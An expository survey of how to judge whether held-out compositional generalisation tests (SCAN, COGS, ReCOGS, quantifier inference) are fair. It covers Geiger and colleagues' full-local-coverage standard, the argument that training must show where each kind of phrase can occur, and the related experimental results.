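# When is a held-out compositional test fair? How much training data must show before novel combinations can test generalisation

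## What a held-out combination test asks of a learner

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that a learner has met in other combinations. An English speaker who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even without having heard it before. Linguists usually attribute this to compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Whether neural networks have this ability is an old dispute. From 1988 onwards, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others argued that networks cannot capture it because they only associate things with one another. In the last decade, researchers have built benchmarks to test whether networks can generalise in this way.

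In most of these benchmarks, the designer chooses a set of parts, such as words, and a rule that determines the right answer for every way of combining them. The designer then holds some combinations out of the training data, trains a model on the rest, and tests it on the held-out combinations. A fair test requires every part of a held-out combination to occur somewhere in training. It also requires the model to do well on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Otherwise, the model could fail on the held-out combinations simply because it never learned the task.

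### SCAN: one verb kept apart

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of commands in simplified English that a network must turn into sequences of actions. The language has 13 words and 6 actions, and its grammar generates exactly 20,910 commands. One of them is "jump opposite left and walk thrice", for which the correct output is

`LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK`

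Here "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" repeats an action three times, and "and" joins two sequences.

In the best-known version of the test, training contains every kind of command for walking, running and looking, but the only command for jumping is the bare word "jump", with the output JUMP. Lake and Baroni repeated that pair until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so that the network would learn it well. The test consists of all the longer commands containing "jump". Their best recurrent network, a design that was then standard for language, got 1.2% of these right. When they divided the commands at random, with 80% for training, the best network scored 99.8%.

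Lake and Baroni ran the same experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, and the best score was 90.3%. The two designs are identical in description, but they point to a difference in the outputs. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so training is full of examples of its use, whereas JUMP occurs in the answer to only one command. A description of what the designer removed can therefore omit something that affects the result considerably.

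### COGS: new words in old places, old phrases in new places

Kim and Linzen (2020) brought the test closer to natural language in *COGS*, where the input is an English sentence and the output is its logical form, a formal expression of its meaning. In the lightly simplified notation of *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023), the logical form of "Paula painted a cake" consists of three statements joined by `AND`. The statement `paint.agent(x_1, Paula)` means that Paula did the painting, `paint.theme(x_1, x_3)` means that `x_3` was the thing painted, and `cake(x_3)` means that `x_3` is a cake. The labels come from word positions, counted from zero, so `x_1` stands for the act of painting and `x_3` for the cake. An output counts as correct only if it matches the expected string exactly.

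COGS has a single training set of 24,155 examples, and its test set covers 21 kinds of gap in that training set, with 1,000 sentences for each. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, count 18 of the 21 as lexical and 3 as structural. Lexical generalisation means using a known word in a position where it never appeared in training, though the sentence pattern is familiar. Structural generalisation means using a known kind of phrase in a position where no phrase of that kind appeared in training. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, stress that in the structural case it does not matter which words fill the phrase, so swapping "cake" for "pizza" leaves the same gap.

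Two of the tests serve as examples throughout. The proper-name task is lexical. Training contains the name "Paula" only once, alone, with the output `Paula`, while many other names appear as subjects and objects of sentences. The model must then handle "Paula painted a cake" and "James rolled Paula". The subject-modifier task is structural. In training, prepositional phrases that modify a noun occur only inside the object of a sentence, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". At test time they occur inside the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". The correct logical form opens with `*cake(x_1)` and `*table(x_4)`, where the asterisk marks "the" rather than "a". Then `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)` means that the cake is on the table, and `burn.theme(x_5, x_1)` means that the cake is what burned. Each part of the English sentence is familiar from training, which includes both cakes on tables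 and cakes as subjects.

The first scores are now dated, and they come from small networks trained only on the benchmark's own examples. The Transformer that Kim and Linzen trained in 2020 scored 0% on the proper-name task, whether the name was the subject or the object, and 0% on the subject-modifier task. But the same network scored 96% on new sentences like those in its training data.

The gap between the two tasks appeared only later. Wu and colleagues trained a small Transformer on the original COGS data and got 97.6% with the unfamiliar name as subject and 62.4% with it as object, while every earlier model in their survey scored 0% on subject modifiers. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) reports 98% on one task and 0% on the other, and describes a series of experiments to explain the gap. *Reinforcement Learning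 for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still treats both benchmarks as standard tests.

### How a failure can mislead

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a low score may reflect "a data limitation that no model could overcome" equally as well as the lack of ability it seems to show. If a designer removed every command containing "thrice" from SCAN and then tested on "walk thrice", nobody would blame the network. In most real cases, it is harder to tell whether the data or the model is at fault.

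The two zeros of 2020 are a good example, since the scores alone gave no way to tell them apart. The zero on proper names went away when others trained similar networks on the same sentences, so the data had been good enough for names. Longer training was probably part of the reason the score improved. Kim and Linzen stopped once performance on ordinary sentences levelled off, whereas Wu and colleagues trained for a fixed 300 passes because earlier work had suggested that stopping early does harm. The zero on subject modifiers persisted, and people still disagree about whether to blame the networks or the data.

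"Jump" is disputed in the same way. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, remark that a learner who has never seen "jump" with an adverb could sensibly conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid command. Natural languages have such gaps. Kim and Linzen's own example is "donate". English allows "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", so a learner who filled every gap by analogy with verbs like "give", which allows both forms, would get "donate" wrong.

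Lake and Baroni suspected that people would manage the test, but granted that the set-up was arguably "too opaque" for a model, which might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set and tested on the rest. With 8 such commands the network got 38.3% right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. They concluded that too little evidence could not fully explain the failures, since a learner that worked by rules would have needed far fewer examples. That seems right, but the steep rise in accuracy with a few more examples suggests that a lack of evidence was part of the problem.

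In a follow-up, Loula and colleagues, including Lake and Baroni, criticised the original test and replaced it with one that only rearranges familiar words, such as "jump", "around" and "right" in "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more evidence of systematic behaviour on the new test, but still held that the networks do not learn compositionally.

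### How a success can mislead

A high score can also overstate a learner's ability to generalise if the test combinations join large pieces it saw in training. In SCAN's random split, the command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" may be absent from training, but each half appears there 83 times. A network can do well by joining remembered pieces, which is how Lake and Baroni describe their 99.8% score. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) makes a related criticism of the harder SCAN tests. Each action in a SCAN output depends very little on the others, so some simple networks do well even with a new verb, without using composition in any interesting way.

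A subtler case arises when a held-out combination looks new but computes much the same thing as one in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained networks on chains of operations on strings of letters, including sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and finding the most frequent letter. Suppose that training includes the chain "keep the vowels, find the most frequent letter, sort", and the test includes "find the most frequent letter, sort, keep the vowels". Given "banana", both chains return "a". They agree on every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel, but differ on a string like "tattoo", where the training chain returns "o" and the test chain returns nothing. A network that had learned the training chain as a single block would therefore get many test items right.

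For networks trained only on final answers, accuracy was near zero when no test chain computed the same function as a training chain, and rose to roughly 80% when every test chain did.

This is harder to check for large language models because the contents of their training data are mostly unknown, as Pruthi and colleagues note. That is one reason so much of the evidence on fairness comes from small networks trained from scratch, where the experimenter can look up what the training data contained.

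### What the data leave open

More than one rule can fit the same training examples, and this underlies the disputes about failure. In the "jump" case, one rule that fits the training commands is that "twice" repeats whatever action comes before it. Another is that "twice" repeats walking, running, looking and turning, but never combines with "jump". Both rules give the right output for every training command and differ only on the test.

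Let *H* be the set of rules that a learner could adopt, and keep only those that give the correct output for every training example. If all the remaining rules give the same output for a held-out combination, the training data determine the answer. Otherwise, the learner's choice among those rules must depend on something other than the data.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. The bias may come from a network's design, from how it trains, or from what it learned beforehand. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) gives the standard reason why every learner needs one, which is that finite observations alone never single out a unique rule. Linguists call a version of this problem the poverty of the stimulus. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus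 Argument* (2026) sets out the argument formally. The sentences children hear are consistent with most of the competing rules, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. On the nativist view, they must therefore bring biases specific to language.

A learner's bias can greatly change its score even when the training set is fixed. Russin and colleagues built a network that handles the meanings of words separately from their order, and trained it on the usual SCAN commands. Its median score on the "jump" test was 91.0% over 25 runs, against 12.5% for the best standard recurrent network they cite. The mean was only 78.4%, so the network's random starting state also mattered. On the subject-modifier task, Yao and Koller report 93% and 78% for two systems that build up meanings along a tree, while ordinary networks scored 0%.

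Whether the training data suffice for a fair test depends on which biases the learner is allowed to bring to them. The fact that some learner passes does not show that the data were sufficient, because a program with the answers written into it would pass with no training data. Anyone who calls a test fair or unfair is therefore also taking a position on bias, often without stating it.

There are five main views on which parts and combinations training must contain before we can learn about the model from the test result. Geiger and colleagues hold that when a computation runs in steps, training must show each step every input it can receive. Jabbar and colleagues want the training data to make it possible to work out the answer, which for them includes showing where each kind of phrase can occur. Moisio and colleagues think variety can provide much of this evidence, so a model that has trained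 on enough different constructions of one grammatical type, or enough different verbs in SCAN, can reasonably be tested on a new one. Others, such as Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky, think it fair to expect a model to make whatever generalisations people make from comparable evidence. A more mathematical approach is to start from assumptions about how parts combine and work out which sets of seen combinations leave only one possible answer for the unseen ones.

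## Geiger and colleagues' standard of full coverage

The first of these views is the most exact, and it grew out of a test that was too easy. In *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018) generated pairs of sentences like "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock". They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (a "neutral" pair). When they split the pairs randomly into training and test sets, three standard networks scored about 96% on the test. But the same networks scored between 27% and 36% on the test pairs that were neutral only because a noun, verb, adjective or adverb differed between the two sentences.

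In *Evaluating NLU Models with Harder Generalization Tasks*, a set of course slides, Geiger concludes that a random split puts every combination of quantifiers, modifiers and negations in the training data, so a model can do well by memorising those combinations. He therefore wrote a simple program that does the reasoning in steps, and built a tightly restricted training set from which the program could still learn the task perfectly. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues turned that program into a general definition of a fair test.

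### Composition trees

The definition covers problems you can solve in steps, where later steps use only the results of earlier ones. In arithmetic, for example, you work out (2 + 3) × 4 by adding first and then multiplying the result by 4. The multiplication would be the same if the 5 had come from 1 + 4.

A composition tree is a formal description of such a computation. It consists of an ordered tree *T*, a set of possible values for each node, and a function for each node that has children. The leaves hold the parts of the input, the root holds the answer, and the nodes in between hold intermediate results. The set of values that a node *a* can take is its domain, Dom(*a*). If *a* has children *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, its local function takes one value from each child, in order, and returns a value for *a*:

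Func(*a*): Dom(*c*₁) × … × Dom(*c*ₘ) → Dom(*a*)

To compute an answer, you fill in the leaves from the input and apply the local functions from the bottom up until the root has a value. The whole tree computes a function *F* from complete inputs to answers.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny piece of propositional logic. Its sentences look like T ⇒ ¬F, where T and F stand for true and false. The arrow means "if … then" and gives F only when its left side is T and its right side is F. The operator ¬ reverses a truth value, and the operator ε leaves it unchanged. Each sentence has a truth value on the left of the arrow and an operator followed by a truth value on the right. The tree has two local functions. The inner one applies the operator to the right-hand truth value, and the one at the root applies the arrow to the left-hand value and the inner result. With two choices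 for each truth value and two for the operator, there are eight possible sentences.

### The baseline learner

The baseline learner is given the shape of the tree but no information about its functions. Each training example provides a complete input and the correct value at every node above the leaves. These values are the intermediate labels. The learner starts with an empty table for each local function and fills in the tables as follows.

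1. It takes a training example and starts at the root. It looks up the values of the root's children and writes a row in the root's table that links those values to the root's own value.
2. It moves to each child and does the same there, and so on down the tree. At a leaf, it only records the value it finds.
3. It repeats this for every training example.

For example, from T ⇒ ¬F, it records "¬ and F give T" in the inner table and "T and T give T" in the arrow's table. To answer a new question, it works up the tree from the leaves, looking up each step. If a row is missing, it cannot answer.

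This learner never generalises from one row of a table to another. It also keeps a separate table for each node, so nothing it learns about negation in one position helps it with negation elsewhere. It can process a new input only by recombining rows that it collected from different examples. Its inductive bias is that answers come from composing intermediate results along a given tree.

Geiger and colleagues then call a training set fair with respect to a function *F* if the baseline learner learns *F* perfectly from it. Learning *F* perfectly means giving the right answer for every possible input, including any that the designer might hold out.

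They also define a property, full local coverage, that guarantees fairness. A training set has it if some composition tree with shape *T* computes *F* and, for every local function in that tree and every input the function can receive, at least one training example shows the function receiving that input. This is enough because every table is then complete and every row correct, so the lookups just above the leaves return the right values, the next lookups receive the right inputs, and so on up to the root. The paper calls the property sufficient for fairness but also describes fairness as a "minimal requirement" on a test, and whether anything this strong is required is disputed.

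### The eight sentences worked through

Geiger and colleagues put four of the eight sentences in the training set and the other four in the test set. The table lists each local function's inputs and outputs.

| Set | Sentence | Inner step | Arrow step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | ε, F → F | T, F → F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | ¬, F → T | T, T → T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | ¬, T → F | F, F → T |
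| Training | F ⇒ εT | ε, T → T | F, T → T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | ¬, T → F | T, F → F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | ε, T → T | T, T → T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | ¬, F → T | F, T → T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | ε, F → F | F, F → T |

In training, ¬ and ε each receive both T and F, and ⇒ receives all four pairs of truth values. Coverage is therefore complete, and the training set is fair. To evaluate the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the baseline learner first looks up ¬ applied to T, which gives F in the row it stored from F ⇒ ¬T. It then looks up ⇒ applied to T and F, which gives F in the row it stored from T ⇒ εF. It answers F, which is correct.

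Half of the sentences are enough because the arrow receives only a truth value from its right-hand side. That side can produce T in two ways, as εT or ¬F, and a training example with either one in effect covers the other.

Removing F ⇒ ¬T from training leaves the learner with no example of ¬ applied to T, or of ⇒ applied to F and F. The other three sentences are consistent with both ordinary negation and an operator that always returns T, so the data no longer determine which is right.

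The intermediate labels matter as much as the choice of sentences. Suppose a learner knows the shape of the tree but sees only the four final answers, which are F, T, T and T. It could learn that the inner step ignores the truth value and passes on only the operator, and that the arrow gives F when the left side is T and the operator is ε, and T otherwise. These rules fit all four training sentences but give the wrong answer for T ⇒ ¬T and for T ⇒ εT. The four sentences therefore determine the answers only with intermediate labels. This is why Geiger and colleagues require any model they compare with the baseline learner to receive the correct value at every node too.

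### How many examples coverage takes

Full coverage sounds expensive, but it takes far fewer examples than one might expect. Each training example shows each local function exactly one input. Write *k*(*a*) for the number of different inputs that the function at node *a* can receive, and *m* for the size of the smallest training set with full local coverage. Then

max *k*(*a*) ≤ *m* ≤ Σ *k*(*a*)

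where the maximum and the sum run over all nodes with local functions. The lower limit holds because a function with *k*(*a*) inputs needs at least that many examples to show them all. For the upper limit, go through the functions one at a time and choose one example for each input. Such an example always exists if every value in a node's domain can actually arise, because the branches below two sibling nodes share no leaves and you can set them independently.

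In the logic example, each of the two functions has four possible inputs, so the smallest fair set has between four and eight sentences. The set in the table has four. The upper limit rules nothing out here because only eight sentences are possible. In bigger trees, the upper limit is still the sum of the functions' input counts, but the number of complete examples grows by multiplying the choices at the leaves, so the limit soon falls far below the total.

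Geiger and colleagues also give an algorithm that generates fair training sets of varying difficulty. It works up from the leaves. At each node, it goes through every combination of values the children can have, and for each one it collects pieces of input that produce those values. There are often several ways to produce the same value. A setting called the ratio, between 0 and 1, fixes what share of those ways may appear with every combination of values from the sibling nodes. The algorithm divides the remaining ways among the combinations, so that each way appears with only some of them.

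At a ratio of 0, the algorithm divides the two ways of producing a right-hand T between the two possible left-hand values, so that ¬F goes with T and εT goes with F. It divides the two ways of producing a right-hand F in the same manner. One possible result is the training set above. At a ratio of one half, for each right-hand value, one of the two ways appears with both left-hand values and the other with only one, which gives six sentences. At a ratio of 1, both ways appear with both left-hand values, so the training set contains all eight sentences.

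Coverage is complete at every setting, because each combination of values always gets at least one example. The ratio changes how much the training set repeats itself. As the ratio rises, a test item is more likely to closely resemble a training example, and a learner can pass by memorising. Geiger and colleagues point out that a fair test can therefore be trivially easy; fairness ensures only that a hard test is possible to pass.

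### Earlier tests that fall short

Geiger and colleagues apply their standard to two earlier tests of logical reasoning and judge both unfair. The tests use pairs of short sentences with one quantifier each, such as "most dogs bark" and "no dogs bark". For each pair, the model must choose one of seven relations, which can also hold between two words. Besides entailment in either direction, four of these relations matter here. Two expressions are equivalent if they mean the same thing. They are in the negation relation if exactly one of them must hold, and in alternation if they cannot both hold but can both fail. They are independent if none of the other relations holds.

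You can work out the relation between two such sentences in steps, starting with the relations between their nouns and between their verbs. What these imply for the sentences depends on the quantifiers. Dogs are animals, so "every animal barks" entails "some dog barks", but "some animal barks" does not entail "every dog barks". Each pair of quantifiers has a table, which Geiger and colleagues call a joint projectivity signature, that gives the relation between the sentences for each relation between their nouns and verbs. Full coverage requires the training data to include every pair of quantifiers with every relation the pair can take as input.

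Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, held out whole patterns of reasoning. The data were some 12,000 sentence pairs in about 200 small sets, each with its own pattern. In one design, Bowman removed every example of a single pattern, such as all pairs of the form "most *x* *y*" and "no *x* *y*". In another, he removed every example with "most" in one sentence and "no" in the other, whatever the remaining words. The first design leaves a gap in the table for that pair of quantifiers and the second leaves the table empty, so the baseline learner would have no answer in either case.

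On the target set of "most" and "no" pairs, Bowman's network scored 100% in the first design and 93.6% in the second, though only 36.8% and 78.8% over everything he had held out. With "some" and "no" as the target, it scored 0% in both. Bowman's explanation is that the relation between "most" and "no" follows from others that the network had seen. If most dogs bark then some dogs bark, and "some dogs bark" is the negation of "no dogs bark", so "most" and "no" must exclude each other. For "some" and "no", the chains of inference available in training establish only that the two exclude each other, not that one of them must be true, and the network usually gave that weaker answer.

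If Bowman is right, his test with "most" and "no" was unfair to the baseline learner but not to every learner. The reasoning goes through a third sentence, which a composition tree for two sentences does not include. But this does not explain why the network also scored 0% on "some" and "no" when Bowman held out only the examples with the verb "bark" and left the same pattern in training with other words.

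In the other test, from 2018, Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema held out De Morgan's laws for quantifiers. One of these laws makes "all hippos bark" equivalent to "no hippos do not bark". To work this out in steps, a learner must know how a sentence with "all" relates to one with "no" when one verb phrase is the negation of the other. Geiger and colleagues show that only the De Morgan examples in the data contained this information, so the baseline learner could not fill in the row once those examples were removed.

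The SCAN test with "jump" fails this standard in the same way, since "twice" never receives the action JUMP in training. By this standard, therefore, the low score of Lake and Baroni's network does not count against the network.

### The experiment on sentence pairs

For their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of sentences as in 2018. Each sentence has a subject, an optional "does not", an optional adverb, a verb and an object. The subject and object each have a quantifier ("every", "some", "no" or "not every"), an optional adjective and a noun. The two adjectives, two nouns, adverb and verb each have 100 words to choose from, and any two different words are unrelated in meaning. A model therefore only needs to detect whether two words are the same, and the difficulty comes from quantifiers, negation and optional modifiers.

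The composition tree lines up the two sentences slot by slot and works out relations for larger and larger phrases. Take the pair

"every tall kid happily kicks every rock"
"no tall kid does not kick some large rock"

The subjects are the same and therefore equivalent. "Happily kicks" entails "kicks", and "large rock" entails "rock". From these relations and the two object quantifiers, the tree computes that "happily kicks every rock" entails "kicks some large rock", assuming, as the designers do, that large rocks exist. The "does not" in the second sentence changes this relation to alternation, because nobody can happily kick every rock without kicking any large rock. Finally, because the subjects are equivalent and the verb phrases are mutually exclusive, "every" in the first sentence and "no" in the second make the first sentence entail the second.

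This tree defines over 10²⁶ different examples. The nodes that compare two adjectives or two adverbs have the most possible inputs, 101 × 101 = 10,201 each, because each slot can hold one of 100 words or be empty. The nodes that compare nouns or verbs have 10,000 each. The other nodes receive only a handful of relations and quantifier pairs, so the whole tree has about 61,000 inputs in total. The smallest fair training set therefore has between 10,201 and about 61,000 examples, less than one in 10²¹ of all examples.

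Geiger and colleagues trained on many more than that. They ran their algorithm at different ratios, each time drawing 500,000 training examples from the resulting set and 10,000 test examples from outside it. They describe the sets at a ratio of 0 as minimal, in the sense that these sets rarely show one way of producing a value with different sibling values. A smaller set could still be fair, and these sets are large. There are 9,900 ways to pair two different adjectives and 100 ways to pair a noun with itself. Even after the algorithm has divided these among the sibling values, combining what remains gives over 100,000 pairs of noun phrases for a single row of one table. Since a random sample could miss some rows, the researchers also ran the baseline learner on their data and confirmed that it learned the task perfectly.

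The networks also received the intermediate labels. For each pair of sentences, they had to predict twelve relations, one between the full sentences and eleven between their parts, such as "happily kicks" and "kicks". The results below are mean accuracies over five runs in the hardest setting.

| Model | How it handles the two sentences | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | averages the word vectors of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
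| TreeNN | builds a vector for each sentence along its parse tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM encoder | reads each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Attention LSTM | reads word by word and compares words across sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | combines both sentences along the aligned tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | uses the same tree with a more flexible way of combining | 99.9% | 90.3% |

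The first four are standard networks. The last two have the composition tree built in but must learn the local functions. Their scores varied considerably with their random starting state, especially those of CompTreeNN, whose 95% confidence interval extends almost eight points in each direction.

A simple rule that counts negative words would outscore the standard networks. In this data, a contradiction always has an odd number of negative words across its two sentences, counting "no", "not every" and "does not", and an entailment always has an even number. A rule that answered "contradiction" for odd and "entailment" for even would get only the neutral pairs wrong. The three labels are equally common, so it would score about 67%. None of the four standard networks averaged that high, and the best of TreeNN's five runs scored 65.8%.

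The networks probably learned patterns in training that misled them on the test. In the eight logic sentences, for example, the two truth values always differ in the four training sentences and always match in the four test sentences. At a ratio of 0, the algorithm tends to create such patterns because it lets each way of producing a value appear with only some of the possible siblings. A training set can be fair by the 2019 definition and still contain many patterns that mislead a learner that does not already know the tree.

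When Geiger and colleagues withheld the intermediate labels, all six models failed in the hardest setting. They expected this, since the test is then unfair by their standard. But supplying the labels made no significant difference to three of the four standard networks in that setting, and only CBoW improved. As the ratio rose and the test became easier, the two models with the built-in tree quickly reached perfect scores. The other networks did well only when memorisation was enough, except CBoW, which never did well because it ignores word order.

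### "The problem is architecture"

In a section headed "The Problem is Architecture", Geiger and colleagues concluded that the standard networks failed because of their design. Doubling the size of the word vectors barely changed the results, so a lack of capacity did not seem to be the cause. Three of the four networks compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, but the reasoning requires a phrase-by-phrase comparison. The fourth, the attention LSTM, can match words across sentences but cannot combine those matches into larger phrases. The researchers hoped for a general-purpose model that could learn to compare sentences phrase by phrase without a built-in tree.

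That happened within two years. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) took BERT, a Transformer already trained on a large amount of English text, and trained it further on the hardest version of the task. BERT has no built-in tree and no alignment between the sentences. It scored 88.5%, which is better than CompTreeNN, the model the 2021 paper treats as an idealised upper limit, but slightly below CompTreeNTN. By swapping internal states between examples, the researchers found that on many examples BERT computes the relation between two matching phrases and uses it to reach its answer, much as the composition tree does.

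BERT also did better when its training data was fair in the 2019 sense. Without the labelled phrase pairs, its score fell from 88.5% to 54.5%, about the level of the standard networks in 2019. This is probably the best evidence that intermediate labels matter, because a capable model could use them and failed without them.

It is less clear what BERT's success shows about architecture. The 2019 networks had learned from artificial tokens with no prior meaning, while BERT read English words and already had some knowledge of "not" and "every". Geiger and colleagues split "not every" into two words so that BERT could use that knowledge. They also trained a recurrent network from scratch, which scored 46.3% even though it read both sentences as one string, so compressing each sentence separately cannot be the whole explanation for the earlier failures. But this network differed from BERT in both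 design and prior training, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, later solved the task by training BERT's internal states to match the composition tree. They copied the internal state that stands for the relation between two verb phrases from one example into another, then trained the network to give the answer the tree would give after the same swap. BERT reached about 100%. It also reached about 100% when they created new training examples by exchanging verb phrases between sentence pairs, but they note that this removes the gap between training and test. Both methods use the composition tree to give the network more information than the baseline learner gets, so neither result shows that a general-purpose network can solve the task from a minimal fair training set. BERT is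 also small and old by current standards, so its 88.5% doesn't show what today's language models could do.

More recent evidence suggests that design matters for networks trained from scratch. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained networks to take a logical formula and find truth values for its variables that make it true. They kept certain pairs of operators out of training, such as "not" applied directly to "or". Every network scored at least 87% on ordinary test formulas, and in most cases the networks also handled the missing pairs. But when the missing pair was "not" applied to another operator, a plain Transformer failed on even the simplest formulas that contained it. Giving the network information about the formula's structure, through tree-based position codes, recurrence or a graph, helped in two cases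 out of three, though scores on the missing pairs were still much lower than on ordinary formulas.

The networks received no intermediate labels, so Geiger and colleagues would not call this test fair. The test also does not show whether the Transformers lacked the ability or the data. But networks of different designs got different results after training on the same formulas, so gaps in the data cannot be the only reason the plain Transformer failed.

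## The view that training must show where each kind of phrase can occur

Taken literally, Geiger and colleagues' standard makes both COGS tasks unfair, because the baseline learner has no row for a sentence whose subject is "Paula" or for one whose subject contains a prepositional phrase. Jabbar and colleagues agree that the training data must determine the right answer, but they don't require a table with every row filled. For them, a task is well-posed only if a learner can work out the intended answer from the data by noticing which words and phrases behave alike. They argue that this is possible for the proper-name task but not for the subject-modifier task.

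### The trouble with "asleep"

The argument starts from English adjectives. Most can follow "is" and can also come before a noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat". "Asleep" is an exception, since we can say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". Suppose the training data show an adjective only after "is", and the test puts it before a noun. The data are consistent both with a language that allows the adjective before a noun and with one that doesn't.

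Wu and colleagues had raised the same doubt about COGS two years earlier. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, for example in case marking or pronoun use, and learners presumably discover some of these differences by noticing what never occurs. A learner who encounters prepositional phrases only inside objects could reasonably conclude that they can occur only there. Wu and colleagues thought the test was arguably unfair, but still found it reasonable to explore whether models could pass it. Jabbar and colleagues go further and call the test ill-posed.

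The two competing conclusions are easy to write as grammar rules. Let NP stand for a noun phrase and PP for a prepositional phrase:

NP → NP PP
NP_obj → NP PP

Two rules fit every sentence in the COGS training set. The first lets any noun phrase take a prepositional phrase, and the second allows this only for objects. Kim and Linzen designed the test because they expect a learner to adopt the first rule, as children do even though children probably don't hear modifiers in every possible position.

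Jabbar and colleagues say that the intended rule is "ambiguous or even contradicted by the training data". The second half of that phrase sounds too strong, because no training sentence breaks the general rule. But an absence can also count as evidence. In a collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 declarative sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject and over 100 with one in the object. (They conceded that their test might therefore be harder than the problem children face.) Suppose a learner expects the general rule to produce subject modifiers at about that rate, 13 in every 113. The probability that 100 modifiers in a row would all fall inside objects is then

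(100/113)^100 ≈ 1/200,000

whereas the narrow rule makes that outcome certain. A learner who treats the training sentences as a random sample of the language therefore has good reason to choose the narrow rule. A learner who knew that a designer had deliberately taken the other sentences out would have no such reason, but nothing in the training data reveals this.

### Two steps for a name, one for a modifier

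Jabbar and colleagues explain success on the proper-name task in two steps.

1. The learner puts the new name in a class. Training pairs the isolated word "Paula" with a logical form, and other names have logical forms of the same shape. In COGS, the logical form of a name is simply the name, and no other kind of word has an entry like that.
2. The learner applies what training shows about the class. Other names occur as subjects and as objects, so "Paula" can too.

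Once the learner has taken the first step, nothing in the test is structurally new. "Paula painted a cake" has the same pattern as hundreds of training sentences, so the task is much like an ordinary test on new sentences of a familiar kind.

For subject modifiers, a learner can still take the first step. The logical forms show that "on the table" and "in the box" contribute to a sentence's meaning in the same way, so the learner can put them in one class. But no member of that class ever occurs inside a subject in training, so the learner has nothing to apply in the second step.

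By this reasoning, the training data for the SCAN test with "jump" would also give a learner a way to infer the correct outputs, although the baseline learner fails the test. "Walk" alone gives WALK and "jump" alone gives JUMP, so a learner can put the two verbs in the same category and then treat "jump twice" like "walk twice".

The "asleep" example is a problem for this account. "Sleepy" occurs in both positions, so a learner who classed "asleep" with "sleepy" and then took the second step would wrongly accept "the asleep cat". The second step assumes that members of a class share their positions, and the data for the proper-name task don't prove this either, since they also fit a language in which "Paula" is a name that people only ever say on its own. The two COGS tasks probably differ in the strength of their evidence. A long run of object modifiers is much stronger evidence about where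 modifiers can't go than a single isolated example of "Paula" is about where the name can't go.

### Changing the evidence about names

To test the account, Jabbar and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on ReCOGS, Wu and colleagues' revised version of the benchmark. ReCOGS labels people and things with arbitrary numbers instead of word positions, and accepts any answer that matches the correct one after consistent renumbering. With the standard training data, the Transformers scored 95% on new sentences of the familiar kind, 92% on proper names and 1% on subject modifiers. The 92% seems to cover only names as subjects, since the same set-up scored 81% with the name as object.

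They then changed the training data in three ways and tested "Paula" again.

| Training data | "Paula" as subject | "Paula" as object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ReCOGS | 92% | 81% |
| Odd logical form for "Paula" | 3% | 19% |
| No names as subjects | 22% | 40% |
| No names as objects | 85% | 62% |

The odd logical form tests the first step. In ReCOGS, the entry for a name is normally `LAMBDA a . Paula(a)`, where `LAMBDA a` marks a slot for whatever the word describes. Jabbar and colleagues replaced it with

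`LAMBDA a . LAMBDA e . Paula(e) AND theme(e, a)`

which is the kind of entry an intransitive verb has. It treats "Paula" as an event that happens to something. They changed nothing else, and the score for "Paula" as a subject fell by 89 points.

This is strong evidence that the network uses logical forms to identify what kind of word it is processing. But the new entry replaces a clue with a misleading one, and a learner who reasoned perfectly from these data ought to conclude that "Paula" is a verb. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the network would do with no clue.

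Jabbar and colleagues also compared the network's internal representation of "Paula" with those of the other names, using a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.068 with the standard data, 0.037 when no names occurred as subjects, and 0.009 with the odd logical form. Their account predicts this order, but all three numbers are so close to zero that they add little support for it.

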